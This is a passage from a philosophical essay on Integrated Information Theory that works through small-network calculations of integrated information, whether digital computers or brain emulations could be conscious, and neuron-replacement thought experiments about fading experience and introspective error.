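A complex can be highly unified and still have a very simple cause-effect structure. IIT therefore measures the richness of that structure with another quantity, Φ, which adds up two kinds of component, distinctions and relations. A *distinction* is a unit or group of units that has a specific cause and a specific effect inside the complex, which the group's members do not have separately. A *relation* is an overlap between causes or effects that concern the same units in the same states.

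In the pair, A is on, so B must have been on a moment ago and will be on a moment from now. This cause and effect make up one distinction, worth 1 ibit. B is off and has a similar distinction about A, also worth 1 ibit. The two neurons together add no further distinction, since their joint effect is just the two separate effects. A's cause and effect both concern B being on, so they overlap, which counts as a relation worth 1 ibit. B's cause and effect overlap in the same way. The two distinctions and two relations give the pair a Φ of 4 ibits.

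IIT identifies the experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations, and Φ is the amount of it. Two six-unit networks in the same state, with one unit on and five off, show how far Φ can vary. One is a ring in which each unit copies the unit before it, correctly about 98 percent of the time. Its φs is 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65 because it has six distinctions, one for each unit, and few relations among them. The other is a lattice in which the units have different functions and partly overlapping connections. It has 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452.

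Φ depends on what the units could do as well as on what they are doing. A five-unit network in the paper has a Φ of 22.26 when a unit called E is on. Switching E off changes the structure but lowers Φ only somewhat. If an experimenter instead fixes E in the off position, E drops out of the complex, which shrinks to four units with a Φ of 3.35. The five units are in the same state at that moment whether E is merely off or fixed off, yet IIT predicts different experiences. This is a first example of the dissociation that critics find hard to accept, and it involves no difference in material.

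### Three coin counters

The paper's main example of functional equivalence uses three networks that always behave the same way. Each could control an electronic tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each network has three on-off units, one input (coin or no coin) and one output. The units have eight joint states, which serve as the count. Each coin moves the network to the next state, and without a coin it stays in its current state. Holding a unit in one state changes how a network would behave later.

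In one sense, the networks also match internally. All three cycle through eight states in the same order and respond to a coin in the same way at each point in the cycle. They differ in which pattern of on and off units stands for which count, and therefore in how the units have to influence one another. The three results are all calculated at the same point, after the first coin, when one unit is on and two are off.

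| Network | φs (ibits) | Complexes | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter 1 | 2 | one, with all three units | 21.01 |
| Counter 2 | 2 | one, with all three units | 3.64 |
| Counter 3 | 0 | three, with one unit each | low in each |

Counter 1 has six of the seven possible distinctions and many relations. Counter 2 is just as unified but has fewer distinctions and relations, so its experience would be poorer and of a different kind. In counter 3, one unit influences the other two but receives nothing back from them. An ordinary binary counter works the same way, since its first digit flips with every coin, whatever the other digits are, while the later digits flip only when the earlier ones are all on. Cutting the later digits' influence on the first one therefore makes no difference, and the network has no experience as a whole.

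One might object that the three networks differ only in their code, and that how a network stores "three coins" cannot matter to experience. An IIT theorist can reply that a network cannot change its code without changing its wiring, because if the pattern for three coins is different, some unit has to respond to different neighbours. The objection still has some force for anyone who thinks wiring matters only for what it lets a system do, since all three networks do the same thing here.

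The dependencies among the counters' components differ, so the counters do not have the same functional organization in Chalmers's sense and do not refute his principle of organizational invariance. They would be equivalent only at a very coarse level that treats each network as one component with eight states. Chalmers could agree that counter 1 and counter 3 have different experiences, if they have any. The conflict with his principle arises when one system preserves the dependencies among another's components but implements them in different hardware.

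### Unrolling a loop

Any system with loops has a counterpart without them. To reproduce the behaviour of the pair A and B for four steps, an engineer could build five pairs of units in a row, where each unit after the first pair copies the opposite unit in the pair before it. The fifth pair ends up in the state that A and B would have reached after four steps. Signals only move forward, so there is always a cut that makes no difference to the system, and φs is zero.

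In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which introduced IIT 3.0, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) described a feed-forward system that had the same inputs and outputs as a system with feedback but formed no complex. They called it a "zombie", the philosophers' word for something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. The theory's measures have since changed, but it still implies that feed-forward systems are unconscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* makes the general claim that a feed-forward system can carry out the input-output function of any recurrent system with discrete states, so an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one does.

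A network unrolled in this simple way needs a fresh copy of itself for every step, so reproducing one minute of a brain's activity in steps of a millisecond would take 60,000 copies of the brain. The unrolled system also has a different functional organization from the original, since it has many more components. Like the coin counters, the unrolled system weighs against the view that behaviour is enough for experience, which Chalmers also rejects.

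### Why a computer would break up

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a conventional digital computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a human brain in detail. The result about feed-forward systems is not enough to establish this, because ordinary computers contain loops. In the emulated version of the pair, each memory cell can affect the other through the processor, so φs need not be zero.

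The argument depends on what kind of loops these are. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* predicts that hardware with "critical bottlenecks", like feed-forward hardware, would experience nothing or nearly nothing. Two of its small networks help to explain why. In one, five units communicate through a sixth. Many earlier states could have led to the present one and many later states could follow, which dilutes the causal power of any large group. The network therefore breaks up into one two-unit complex and four one-unit complexes. The other network has three closely connected pairs with weak links between them. Cutting the weak links makes little difference, so each pair becomes a separate complex.

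A basic computer resembles both networks. Everything has to pass through the processor, which reads only a few memory cells at any tick. Changing any other cell would affect nothing else until much later. According to IIT, most of the machine is therefore barely connected to the rest at any given moment, and the hardware would split into many small complexes with low Φ.

Changing the program would probably not repair this, because a program is a pattern of states in the computer's memory, and loading a new one does not change the wiring. But φs depends on the current state as well as on the table, and a new program is a new state, so whether every program leaves the computer fragmented still has to be demonstrated.

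Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, built pairs of systems out of simple on-off units. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer (one that keeps its program in memory) that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. They found that, according to IIT, the two systems are not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system's function. They infer that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience. Six of the paper's seven authors also worked on IIT 4.0. The result shows what IIT implies about such computers, but it gives no independent reason to think that IIT is true.

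A functionalist could object that the computer should be analyzed on a longer timescale. Over the hundreds of ticks it takes to update both numbers, A's number affects B's and B's affects A's, just as in the original pair. IIT allows long timescales and large units, so the functionalist could propose counting each simulated neuron as one unit and recovering the original complex. A defender of IIT can reply that this violates the condition on large units. A physical unit for a simulated neuron would have to combine its memory cell with the circuits that update it. But those circuits update all the other simulated neurons too, so there is no separate piece of hardware for each one, and a memory cell joined loosely to a shared processor may be less integrated than the processor alone. This reply relies heavily on a technical condition. Someone who thinks the dependencies are what matter for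 experience will see it as excluding the computer by definition, while a defender of IIT will see it as a consequence of requiring units to exist as physical wholes.

The argument concerns how computers are built, not what they are made of. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to the possibility of consciousness in digital AI systems, and lists IIT's among those about physical implementation rather than the algorithm. It points out that someone can deny that computation produces consciousness and still accept that digital systems could be conscious on suitable hardware. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further, describing IIT as potentially more liberal about machines than its rivals. He reads it as implying that some existing AI systems are already slightly conscious, and that engineers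 could design others with as much consciousness as they liked. This is compatible with the claim that computers break up into small complexes, because a complex of two or three transistors would still have its own extremely simple experience, and a machine with lattices of physical connections could have a very high Φ.

### From six units to a brain

The IIT 4.0 paper acknowledges that the full analysis can be carried out only on idealized systems with a few units. The table alone grows too quickly. A network of 300 on-off neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One would then have to compare all the ways of cutting each candidate system and, for the winning candidate, examine up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, where n is the number of units. Six units allow 63 distinctions and ten allow 1,023. The number of possible relations is much larger, although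 a formula gives their total contribution without listing them. Shortcuts, such as considering only some of the possible cuts, give approximations.

So nobody has calculated φs or Φ for a human brain. IIT theorists base their claims about the brain on comparisons between its anatomy and small networks. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not contribute to experience. They attribute this to its division into modules, which resembles the network of three weakly linked pairs. Loops that run from the cortex through deeper structures and back resemble the six-unit ring, so they expect those loops to add little. The back part of the cortex looks more like the lattice, and they regard it as the most plausible location of the main complex. These comparisons fit several known facts, but theorists chose which anatomical features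 to match, and a detailed calculation could give a different result.

The small calculations are not entirely settled either. For the six-unit lattice, the 2022 preprint reported 24 distinctions and a Φ of 6,747, and the published paper reports 27 distinctions and a Φ of 11,452. Switching off unit E in the five-unit network raised Φ in the preprint but lowers it in the published version. The figures for counters 1 and 2 stayed the same, as did counter 3's φs of zero, but counter 3 went from two complexes to three. The authors say that some choices in the method remain open, including how to treat units outside the system and how to resolve ties. Such revisions don't affect the difference between feed-forward and recurrent systems, because it depends only on whether a free cut exists. Predictions about which of two recurrent systems has the richer experience, or about exactly where a complex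 ends, are less secure.

Integrated information theory's predictions about replacing neurons vary in certainty. If a feed-forward device replaced all of a brain's neurons, the resulting system would have a φs of zero on any version of the theory. If the replacement is a computer with loops, the prediction rests on Findlay and colleagues' analysis of a very simple machine and on the assumption that larger computers resemble it. For a partly replaced brain, the prediction also depends on how the boundaries of the main complex shift as each neuron is replaced, which nobody can calculate for a system of this size.

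## What integrated information theory predicts as neurons are replaced

IIT theorists have written mostly about the living brain and the fully artificial one, so predictions for a hybrid brain, with both living neurons and substitutes, have to be inferred from the theory's rules. These predictions depend on whether the substitutes are artificial neurons wired to one another as the old ones were, digital chips that compute each neuron's output on the spot, or a relay to a computer outside the skull.

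### Chips that keep the old wiring

IIT's prediction is simplest for neuromorphic replacement. The theory's calculation starts from a table of how the units respond to one another, whatever they are made of. If each artificial neuron responds to every pattern of signals as the old one would have, and sends its own signals directly to the same neighbours, the table stays the same after every operation, and so does everything IIT derives from it. The woman looking at the tomato should therefore see the same red after all her neurons have been replaced.

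*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a complete silicon brain would be conscious "in the same sense as we are" if it met IIT's requirements and its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. An advocate of IIT told Communications of the ACM that a machine with a very different architecture from today's computers might become conscious if its integrated information were high enough. IIT is therefore consistent with Chalmers's view of neuromorphic parts, but not with the view that experience needs living tissue.

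The chip must match its neuron's responses even to signals that never arrive, because the table includes states that the brain may never reach. A chip that only replayed the firing its neuron was going to produce anyway would leave the woman's speech unchanged but would change the table. The chip's internal structure can matter too. If an artificial neuron contained a very tightly integrated circuit, that circuit might have a higher φs than the whole set of neurons the chip belonged to. By the rule for overlapping sets, the circuit would then be a complex of its own, and the brain's complex would exclude the chip. If this inference from the rule is right, keeping the old wiring does not quite guarantee the old experience.

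### A digital chip in the neuron's place

Chalmers's chip keeps the neuron's place among its neighbours but computes its output digitally. IIT's prediction depends on whether the chip counts as one unit. In the version of the theory that Tononi and Koch published in 2015, in *Consciousness*, a unit needs only two or more internal states, inputs that can influence those states and outputs that depend on them. A digital chip has all of these. If it counts as one unit and responds as the neuron did, the table is unchanged and so is the woman's experience.

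The current version of the theory is stricter, because it requires a large unit to be more integrated than any of its parts. If the circuitry in Chalmers's chip computes each output from only the latest inputs, nothing travels back from effector to transducer, so the chip as a whole has a φs of zero and cannot be a unit. A chip that keeps a running record of the neuron's voltage does contain a loop, but it is far from obvious that the whole chip would be more integrated than any of its parts. A lookup table and a detailed simulation might therefore differ in whether they count as units, although Chalmers treats them as interchangeable.

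A chip that failed this test would not be part of the complex. It would still send signals to its neighbours, but under IIT these would count as outside influences, like signals from the eyes. The woman would lose some of her cause-effect structure with each such chip, even though the surgeon had kept every connection.

A living neuron has to pass the same test, and nobody has shown by calculation that it does. *Consciousness* predicts that the units of experience are whatever size gives the highest Φ, and suggests they are single neurons or local groups of neurons rather than parts of neurons or whole brain areas. If the units are local groups, one chip among a hundred neurons would matter only if it changed how the group acted on other groups, or made the group so much less integrated that it stopped being a unit. IIT's prediction is therefore least clear for the case Chalmers used, in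 which chips replace neurons one at a time.

### Moving the neurons to an outside computer

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, changes the operation to make IIT's prediction clearer. He begins with the usual story, in which teams of nanobots measure each neuron, map its connections, turn themselves into a digital equivalent and take over. He wants to test Tononi and Koch's claim that a digital simulation of a brain would experience almost nothing. The usual operation would not test this, because the digital neurons would still sit inside the brain's physical feedback loops, which IIT seems to require for a high Φ. The operation therefore has to replace the connections as well as the neurons.

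In the revised operation, the nanobots only relay signals:

1. They digitize the signals arriving at a neuron and transmit them to an external computer.
2. The computer works out what the neuron would have done and sends back the result.
3. The nanobots pass the result on to the neuron's living neighbours.
4. When a neighbour's turn comes, the computer also takes over the axons, synapses and dendrites between the two neurons. Signals between them no longer pass through the brain.
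5. As the living neighbours disappear, the nanobots have less and less to do, until the whole network runs on the computer.

Ten neurons that each connect to all the others in both directions have 10 × 9 = 90 direct links before any are replaced.

| Neurons replaced | Links between living neurons | Links relayed between brain and computer | Links simulated inside the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
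| 1 | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 32 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 56 |
| 9 | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A link between two living neurons survives only if neither is replaced, so in a large network the surviving share of links is close to the square of the surviving share of neurons. About 81 percent of the links remain after the surgeon replaces a tenth of the neurons, about 25 percent after she replaces half, and about 1 percent after she replaces nine-tenths.

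These are counts of connections, and Φ could fall faster or more slowly than they do. The counts may also overstate how much the surviving neurons affect one another, because IIT holds everything outside a set in its current state when calculating the set's Φ. Suppose each of the ten neurons fires when at least five of its nine inputs are active, and five neurons now run on the computer. Each living neuron then has four living inputs and five relayed ones. If all five relayed inputs are active, it fires whatever its living neighbours do, so their links to it make no difference at that moment. If only three are active, the living neighbours determine whether it fires.

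Signals can still travel from one living neuron to another through the computer, so the hybrid brain remains one connected system. Under IIT, though, the computer would probably not be part of the main complex. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, the preprint of their 2015 paper, report simulations in which loops that leave a complex and re-enter it remain outside the complex. They also discuss two people in conversation. The speakers affect each other, so the pair has some integrated information, but far less than either brain has alone, so under IIT they have two separate experiences and no joint one. By the same reasoning, the surviving neurons would form a complex that communicates with the computer but does not include it.

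### Does the hybrid brain have zero Φ?

In *The Problem with Phi*, Michael Cerullo (2015) imagines replacing neurons with nanobots whose effectors are in the brain. A conventional digital computer does their computing with a feed-forward algorithm and communicates with them by radio. He claims that IIT would give the hybrid of neurons and nanobots zero Φ, and concludes that the person would experience fading qualia.

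This cannot be right for a brain with a single nanobot, because billions of living neurons still act directly on one another. Even if the set containing all the neurons and the nanobot had zero Φ, IIT also considers smaller sets, and the set of remaining neurons would still have positive Φ. If a single replacement did reduce Φ to zero, the person's experience would vanish when the first neuron was replaced instead of fading, and Cerullo himself considers it highly implausible that one neuron could make that difference.

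The living neurons may remain connected until very late. In the ten-neuron network, the last two survivors still influence each other, like neurons A and B in the earlier example. If each neuron in a larger network had 1,000 partners and the surgeon chose neurons at random, each survivor would still have about ten living partners after she had replaced 99 percent. Because of these links, we should not expect integrated information to be zero throughout, though a few links do not imply a rich experience and some may have no effect at a given moment.

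Cerullo's claim is closer to the truth once no neurons remain. The effectors send signals to the body but do not act on one another, so as a group they have a φs of zero. The computer's hardware contains loops even when its algorithm is feed-forward, so IIT predicts traces of experience in its many small complexes, but no experience resembling the person's.

Cerullo's objection still applies after the number is corrected, because a large unnoticed loss of experience would trouble IIT nearly as much as a total one. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) treats the objection as a problem of "radical dissociation between experience and cognition". This dissociation occurs as soon as the woman's experience shrinks while her judgements stay the same, even if Φ is still above zero.

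### Dimming, losing parts and breaking up

Shanahan considers three possibilities: experience vanishes at a threshold, fades gradually or persists. He says Tononi and Koch's argument commits them to gradual fading, with Φ decreasing as the simulated share of the neurons rises. But their argument is about a finished simulation, so if IIT is true, it establishes where Φ would end up but not how Φ would change during the replacement.

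In IIT, experience can decline in more than one way because Φ adds up distinctions and relations. These can all weaken, which is the theory's closest equivalent to the whole scene dimming. Tononi and Koch simulated something like this by adding noise to the connections among a set of "cortical" areas, to imitate the chemical changes that make a person drowsy. Alternatively, some distinctions and relations can disappear while others remain, leaving the system as unified as before but with a poorer structure, like coin counter 2.

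Replacing neurons with relays should mainly remove parts of the experience, since a distinction that depends on a neuron is lost when that neuron leaves the complex. The losses could be steep, because ten units allow at most 1,023 distinctions and five allow at most 31, though the wiring determines how many of these exist. The woman is more likely to lose particular contents, such as the difference between two reds or one corner of the scene, while others stay vivid. IIT gives no reason to expect her tomato to turn a uniform pale pink. This prediction of piecemeal loss is an inference, but it matches the alternative to fading that Mallah described for partial brains.

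Tononi and Koch consider what would happen if the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, gradually became less effective. IIT predicts that at some point a minimal further change would split one experience into two, because the Φ of the whole brain would have dropped below that of each half. An early paper on the theory, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, describes this split in a simplified model network. When the "callosal" links are cut, two smaller complexes replace the main one. A further complex of much lower Φ still includes both halves, joined through a shared "subcortical" element, but the theory's current rule for overlapping sets would not allow this further complex.

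Tononi and Koch's simulation of drowsiness shows both patterns. As the connections weaken, the Φ of the main complex first falls, and then the complex breaks into small ones with low Φ. After the break, five small complexes have a Φ of 0.19 each, while the larger system that contains them has a Φ of 0.03.

A neuron-by-neuron replacement could follow the same course, with stretches of smooth decline separated by abrupt changes of border. Whether the amount of experience also jumps at these changes depends on the version of the theory. In the 2015 version, one quantity selects the complex and measures the amount of experience. When a smaller set overtakes a larger one, the two have the same value, so the border jumps but the amount does not. IIT 4.0 selects the complex by φs and measures the amount by Φ. Two sets can have equal φs at the crossover but very different Φ, so the amount of experience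 may also drop sharply. This inference assumes that replacing one neuron changes each set's φs only slightly.

Cerullo reports an objection by Schwitzgebel in which a tiny organism becomes part of someone's brain, the organism and the brain together form a larger conscious system, and the person immediately loses consciousness. Under IIT, however, the larger system would take over only if it scored higher, not because it was larger, and its experience might then differ very little from the one the person was already having. The objection shows that IIT lets a small physical change determine which system has the experience, but not that the experience itself would change much.

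### One region first, or neurons at random

The order of replacement doesn't affect the link count in the ten-neuron network, because every neuron connects to every other. Brains are not wired so evenly. Suppose instead that the ten neurons form two groups of five, with all possible links inside each group and one link in each direction between the groups, for a total of 42. Replacing one whole group leaves the 20 links inside the other group, while replacing five neurons at random leaves only about nine links on average.

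Suppose the woman's visual cortex is replaced first. She loses some visual content early on, while the remaining visual neurons still belong to the main complex. The rest of her cortex keeps all its internal links. As more visual neurons are replaced, the set that includes the remaining ones becomes less integrated, until a set that leaves them out is more integrated. The remaining visual neurons would then drop out of the complex together. They might form a small complex with a meagre experience of its own, as a severed half of the brain forms a large one. The woman could lose the last of her colour experience in one operation while thousands of visual neurons were still alive, and her experience of sounds or of her own body might hardly change.

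Random replacement removes living neurons from every area at once, so no intact region is left to take over. It most resembles the simulation of drowsiness, in which Φ declines throughout the network until the main complex breaks into small ones. During replacement, these small complexes would form wherever the remaining living neurons were most closely connected. In deep sleep, neural activity changes as the interactions weaken, but during replacement the living neurons fire exactly as they would have in a waking brain, because the computer supplies every missing signal.

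According to IIT, replacing some neurons should not affect experience at all. The theory already excludes the cerebellum from experience, and the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to Tononi and Koch. A surgeon who began there could replace about four-fifths of the brain's neurons with a computer simulation and leave the main complex almost unchanged, as long as the cortex received the same signals. Shanahan's claim that Φ declines as the simulated share rises would be false for this sequence. The claim is a reasonable guess about the early stages of replacing cortical neurons at random, but Tononi and Koch's predictions about splitting count against it as a description of the whole process.

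### Does an emulation keep the causal organization?

These predictions of loss assume that the computer lacks the causal organization of the neurons it replaces, which a functionalist can deny. In the emulated version of A and B, A's number still affects B's. That influence passes through a processor, but in a living brain it would also have passed through intermediaries, a synapse and a chemical. According to IIT, the difference is that a synapse serves one connection while the processor serves all of them. The two sides agree about how the computer works but disagree about which of its causal relations matter for experience.

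Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026) gives functionalists a stricter account of what an emulation must preserve. It draws on work about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, including Chalmers's *On implementing a computation* (1994). If any mapping from physical states to computational ones were enough, almost everything would implement almost every computation. The mapping therefore has to preserve the transitions between states across the whole range of inputs and disturbances, not just those in one recorded run. Kanai and Ma add that the states must be the system's own, meaning that each must affect how the system responds to disturbances, however an observer labels it.

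They illustrate this with a system of two on-off variables, x and y, and an input. At each tick, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, reversed if the input is on. Three devices can produce the same outputs. The first has a register for each variable and overwrites both at every tick. The second unrolls the first, using a new pair of units for each tick. The third is a table that stores the output for every history of inputs.

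An experimenter can tell the three devices apart by intervening on their internal parts. In the device with registers, she can hold y at one value by clamping a single part, which changes how both variables evolve. In the unrolled version, no single part plays the role of y, so she would have to set a different unit at every tick. The table need not contain anything that corresponds to y. The unrolled version and the table match only the original's outward behaviour. Kanai and Ma conclude that the device with registers also has the original's organization, even if the registers are ordinary memory cells controlled by a clock.

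This account treats Shanahan's operation and Cerullo's differently. If Shanahan's computer keeps a lasting number for each neuron and updates it using the others, it seems to have the same organization as the neurons, and the woman's experience should persist from the first replacement to the last. The relevant system would be the living neurons, the radio link and the computer together. A feed-forward program that used fresh units for each step would have no lasting part to play each neuron's role. A functionalist who thinks such parts matter could agree with IIT that experience would be lost. A program that kept moving A's number to new places in memory would be harder to classify. Kanai and Ma do not discuss neuron replacement in this detail, so these conclusions are applications of their criteria.

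Their formal result is modest, as they acknowledge. They show that if experience depends on this kind of organization, two systems that share it have the same experience, which follows almost immediately from the definitions. They also leave open whether a real stored-program computer would have this organization. They mainly ask anyone who denies that a simulation has experience to name the structure it lacks. IIT meets this demand because it specifies the cause-effect structure, which can be calculated for small systems, as Findlay and colleagues did for a simple computer. The functionalist's remaining option is to argue that IIT specifies the wrong structure.

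Kanai and Ma object that analyses of computers take the hardware elements as the units, which they consider a choice made from outside the system. They argue that a unit could instead be a combination of elements, and that such combinations might capture the computer's own organization better. They accept that IIT could in principle use such units, and an IIT theorist can reply that the theory already compares them.

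Integrated information theory also has a rule that only the highest-scoring description of a system has an experience. Kanai and Ma leave open whether one system can have experiences at several levels of detail at once. If it can, the computer's hardware could consist of many tiny complexes while the emulated brain, described more coarsely, had the woman's experience. *Consciousness* defends the rule on grounds of parsimony, since without it the same causal difference would be counted many times. Cerullo considers the rule untestable because none of us could discover that we were part of another conscious entity. For the same reason, introspection could not show that the rule was false.

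Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe such disputes as disagreements about which grain of description is critical for consciousness. They treat a system's computational organization and its intrinsic causal structure as separate levels, so a theorist can accept that the outside computer preserves the computation and still expect experience to be lost. Unlike IIT, Kanai and Ma have no rule for finding the right grain. They recognize this as an open problem and mention integrated information as one possible criterion. If they adopted it, they would have to accept IIT's prediction about the outside computer wherever the hardware turned out to have the higher score.

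## Unnoticed fading: the argument from error and the replies

If IIT is right about the outside computer, the woman looking at the tomato loses parts of her experience but keeps describing it as she always has. Critics say that no rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, so a theory with this consequence must be false. IIT's defenders have accepted something close to this consequence, but their clearest statements are about finished machines, not about a person whose neurons are being replaced.

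### What the theorists accept

Two defenders of IIT, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi, write in *What we are is more than what we do* that what a system does ("doing") can be dissociated from what it experiences ("being"). In their example, a person looks at a screen that is blank except for a single dot. She can fix her eyes on the dot, and a machine could point a camera at it. But she also experiences an extended space full of places that touch, overlap and contain one another. They argue that if nothing inside the machine could account for such a rich structure, its success at finding the dot is no reason to credit it with her experience. They say the same about a computer that simulated a person's neural activity in extraordinary detail.

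Tononi and Koch defend this conclusion by comparing experience to mass. A program that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and they think a program that simulates a brain does not produce experience, because experience also requires real causal power. This will persuade only people who already think experience is like mass. A functionalist thinks experience is more like calculating, and a program that simulates a calculator really does calculate. Tononi and Koch also grant that the computer running the simulation is as real as a brain, so their argument depends on which complexes the computer's hardware forms.

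Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, claim that IIT's postulates can prove that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they were functionally equivalent to us. Like Findlay and colleagues' analysis, the proof assumes that IIT is true.

In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren, Tononi and colleagues call behavioural, functional and neural correlates essential tools, but they object to the assumption that science can account only for objective properties. Tononi and Koch add that a dreamer can have vivid experiences while lying still and silent, and they doubt that a sleepwalker who walks and speaks is experiencing anything. These examples separate experience from behaviour but not from functional organization, because a sleepwalker's brain is not doing what a waking brain does.

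All these statements are about finished systems. If a computer has only traces of experience but insists that it is fully conscious, IIT implies that nobody in the machine holds a false belief, because the machine contains no subject who could hold one. Chalmers's argument is about Joe, who is conscious and mistaken. A theorist can accept IIT's account of the computer without taking a position on Joe.

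Critics connect the two. Shanahan and Cerullo each infer that experience would fade, as the previous section described. Kyumin Moon and Hongju Pae, in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, argue that IIT must accept fading qualia because it allows functionally identical systems to differ in experience. The inference is reasonable but limited. If small replacements lead from a conscious brain to a system with almost no experience, experience must decline somewhere along the way. But how it declines, and therefore how wrong the person is at each stage, depends on calculations that nobody can yet carry out for a brain.

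### Can a rational person be so wrong?

Moon and Pae retell Joe's story with a woman called Mary, who is looking at a tomato. They consider two responses that defenders of IIT could give. Defenders could try to explain how Mary notices the change, but her processing, like Joe's, doesn't allow for a new belief. Or they could concede that she doesn't notice, which Moon and Pae think is too implausible to accept on the basis of such a young theory.

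How wrong Mary is depends on what she has lost. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, a collection of responses to a critique of IIT, argues that the theory's "amount" of consciousness can't be the number of experiences, their intensity, the information they represent, or the share of that information the person can access. In IIT 4.0, Φ adds up distinctions and relations. Mary's statement "the tomato is bright red" is not about how many of these there are, so her Φ could fall a long way while she remained right about the tomato. Her statement becomes false when she loses the redness itself, as she eventually would through the piecemeal losses described in the previous section.

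Moon and Pae cite Eric Schwitzgebel's work on how unreliable introspection is. He answers Chalmers that ordinary people already make mistakes this large. Some people say that at any moment they experience a wide scene in precise detail, along with background sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. If these people's experiences are broadly alike, one group is badly wrong, although everyone in it is awake and sane. The mistake could arise because checking whether you feel your shoes may produce the feeling, just as opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is on turns it on.

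An IIT theorist can use this reply only in part. Tononi and Boly reject the common claim that we experience much less than we think. They hold that every experience is immensely rich, even one of darkness and silence, so in their view people who report sparse experience are mistaken. These people underestimate how rich their experience is, which is the opposite of Mary's error. Ordinary life, as IIT describes it, therefore shows that a rational person can be far wrong about the richness of her experience, but it offers no precedent for overestimating it as Mary does.

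A defender of Chalmers can also point out that attention often corrects ordinary mistakes. People who miss a change in a picture see it once somebody points to it. But Mary could find nothing wrong however long she attended to the tomato, because attention has the same effects in her brain as it did before.

Suppose introspection is the work of a region at the front of the brain, which receives signals from the visual areas at the back. If a surgeon replaces the back without changing the signals to the front, as the thought experiment guarantees, the front cannot detect the operation. A perfect illusion could likewise fool a person's eyes by sending them the same light as a real scene, and nobody finds that absurd. If introspection is one part of the brain monitoring another, it should be just as easy to fool, and Mary's error no longer seems absurd.

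Many people will reject the idea that introspection resembles perception. They think that when someone has a headache, there is no channel between the pain and her awareness of it that a surgeon could tamper with. On their view, I can be wrong about a tomato because it is at a distance from me, but I am not at a distance from my experience of it. The reply from fallibility therefore works for people who accept the comparison with perception, but it needs a separate argument against those who don't. IIT's founders would struggle to give that argument, because they treat their own experience as beyond doubt.

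A popular form of Chalmers's argument is that you would notice if your consciousness were fading. Stephen Downes summarizes Schwitzgebel's objection to it, the "audience problem". The person with silicon neurons reports that nothing has changed, but the argument is meant for people who doubt that silicon supports experience, and they have no reason to trust that report. The objection succeeds against any version that relies on testimony. It is weaker against the 1995 version, which does not use Joe's report as evidence. In that version, the doubter must accept that a conscious person's judgements no longer match his experience, whether or not she trusts his testimony.

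### Thoughts that fade too

A theorist can also deny that Mary is wrong by arguing that her beliefs about her experience partly consist of that experience. On this view, the red she sees is part of her thought about it, so if the red disappears, the thought also disappears or becomes a different one.

This fits IIT well. Tononi and Boly hold that the meaning of an experience is the same as its feeling, and that both concrete and abstract contents are parts of a cause-effect structure. Albantakis and Tononi write that complex behaviour is meaningless unless a conscious being performs it. On this view, Mary's words "I see bright red" stay the same while the thought behind them fades, until no thought remains that could be false.

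Moon and Pae repeat Chalmers's charge that such a change would detach thought from the brain. The charge fails here because Mary's thoughts change as a result of a physical change in her brain's causal structure. Her functional organization does stay the same, but claiming that beliefs depend only on functional organization assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove.

The reply works for a fully replaced brain, but a partly replaced brain is a harder case. As with Mallah's objection about partial replacement, an IIT theorist would have to show that a thought about seeing red depends on the replaced visual areas as well as on the surviving neurons that support Mary's judgements. IIT could settle this kind of claim by calculation for a small enough system, but not for one as large as a brain.

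Even if the calculation came out right, so that Mary was no longer mistaken about her experience, she would be losing the ability to think about it, and she would not notice that either. Some people will find this easier to accept than an error, since we have no firm intuition that a person must be able to detect gaps in her own thinking. Others will say that someone who can talk perfectly sensibly about the colour of a tomato is obviously thinking about it.

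### Aware of the loss and unable to report it

Cerullo instead says that if consciousness slowly fades, "the subject will be aware of this", but she cannot act on what she knows or report it, because her brain functions exactly as it did before. He says that in dancing qualia, too, the subject would undergo bizarre changes and be unable to act on them.

In Chalmers's thought experiment, Joe doesn't notice his experience fading, and Chalmers finds this implausible. Cerullo's subject does notice, like Searle's patient, and Chalmers's reply to Searle applies to her too.

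IIT does not predict Cerullo's version either. For the woman to be aware of the loss, part of her remaining cause-effect structure would have to amount to the thought that her experience is fading. Removing neurons from a complex can alter what the others specify, so IIT does not strictly rule out new contents. But nothing would make those contents an accurate thought about the operation, or keep that thought accurate as more neurons were removed. The surviving neurons fire just as they would have in a healthy brain, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the pattern that used to accompany enjoying a tomato now accompanied panic.

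Proponents of IIT have to defend Chalmers's version, in which the victim never finds out about the loss. Cerullo's version is frightening and would make the operation a form of torture, but it isn't a consequence of IIT, so objections to it don't count against the theory.

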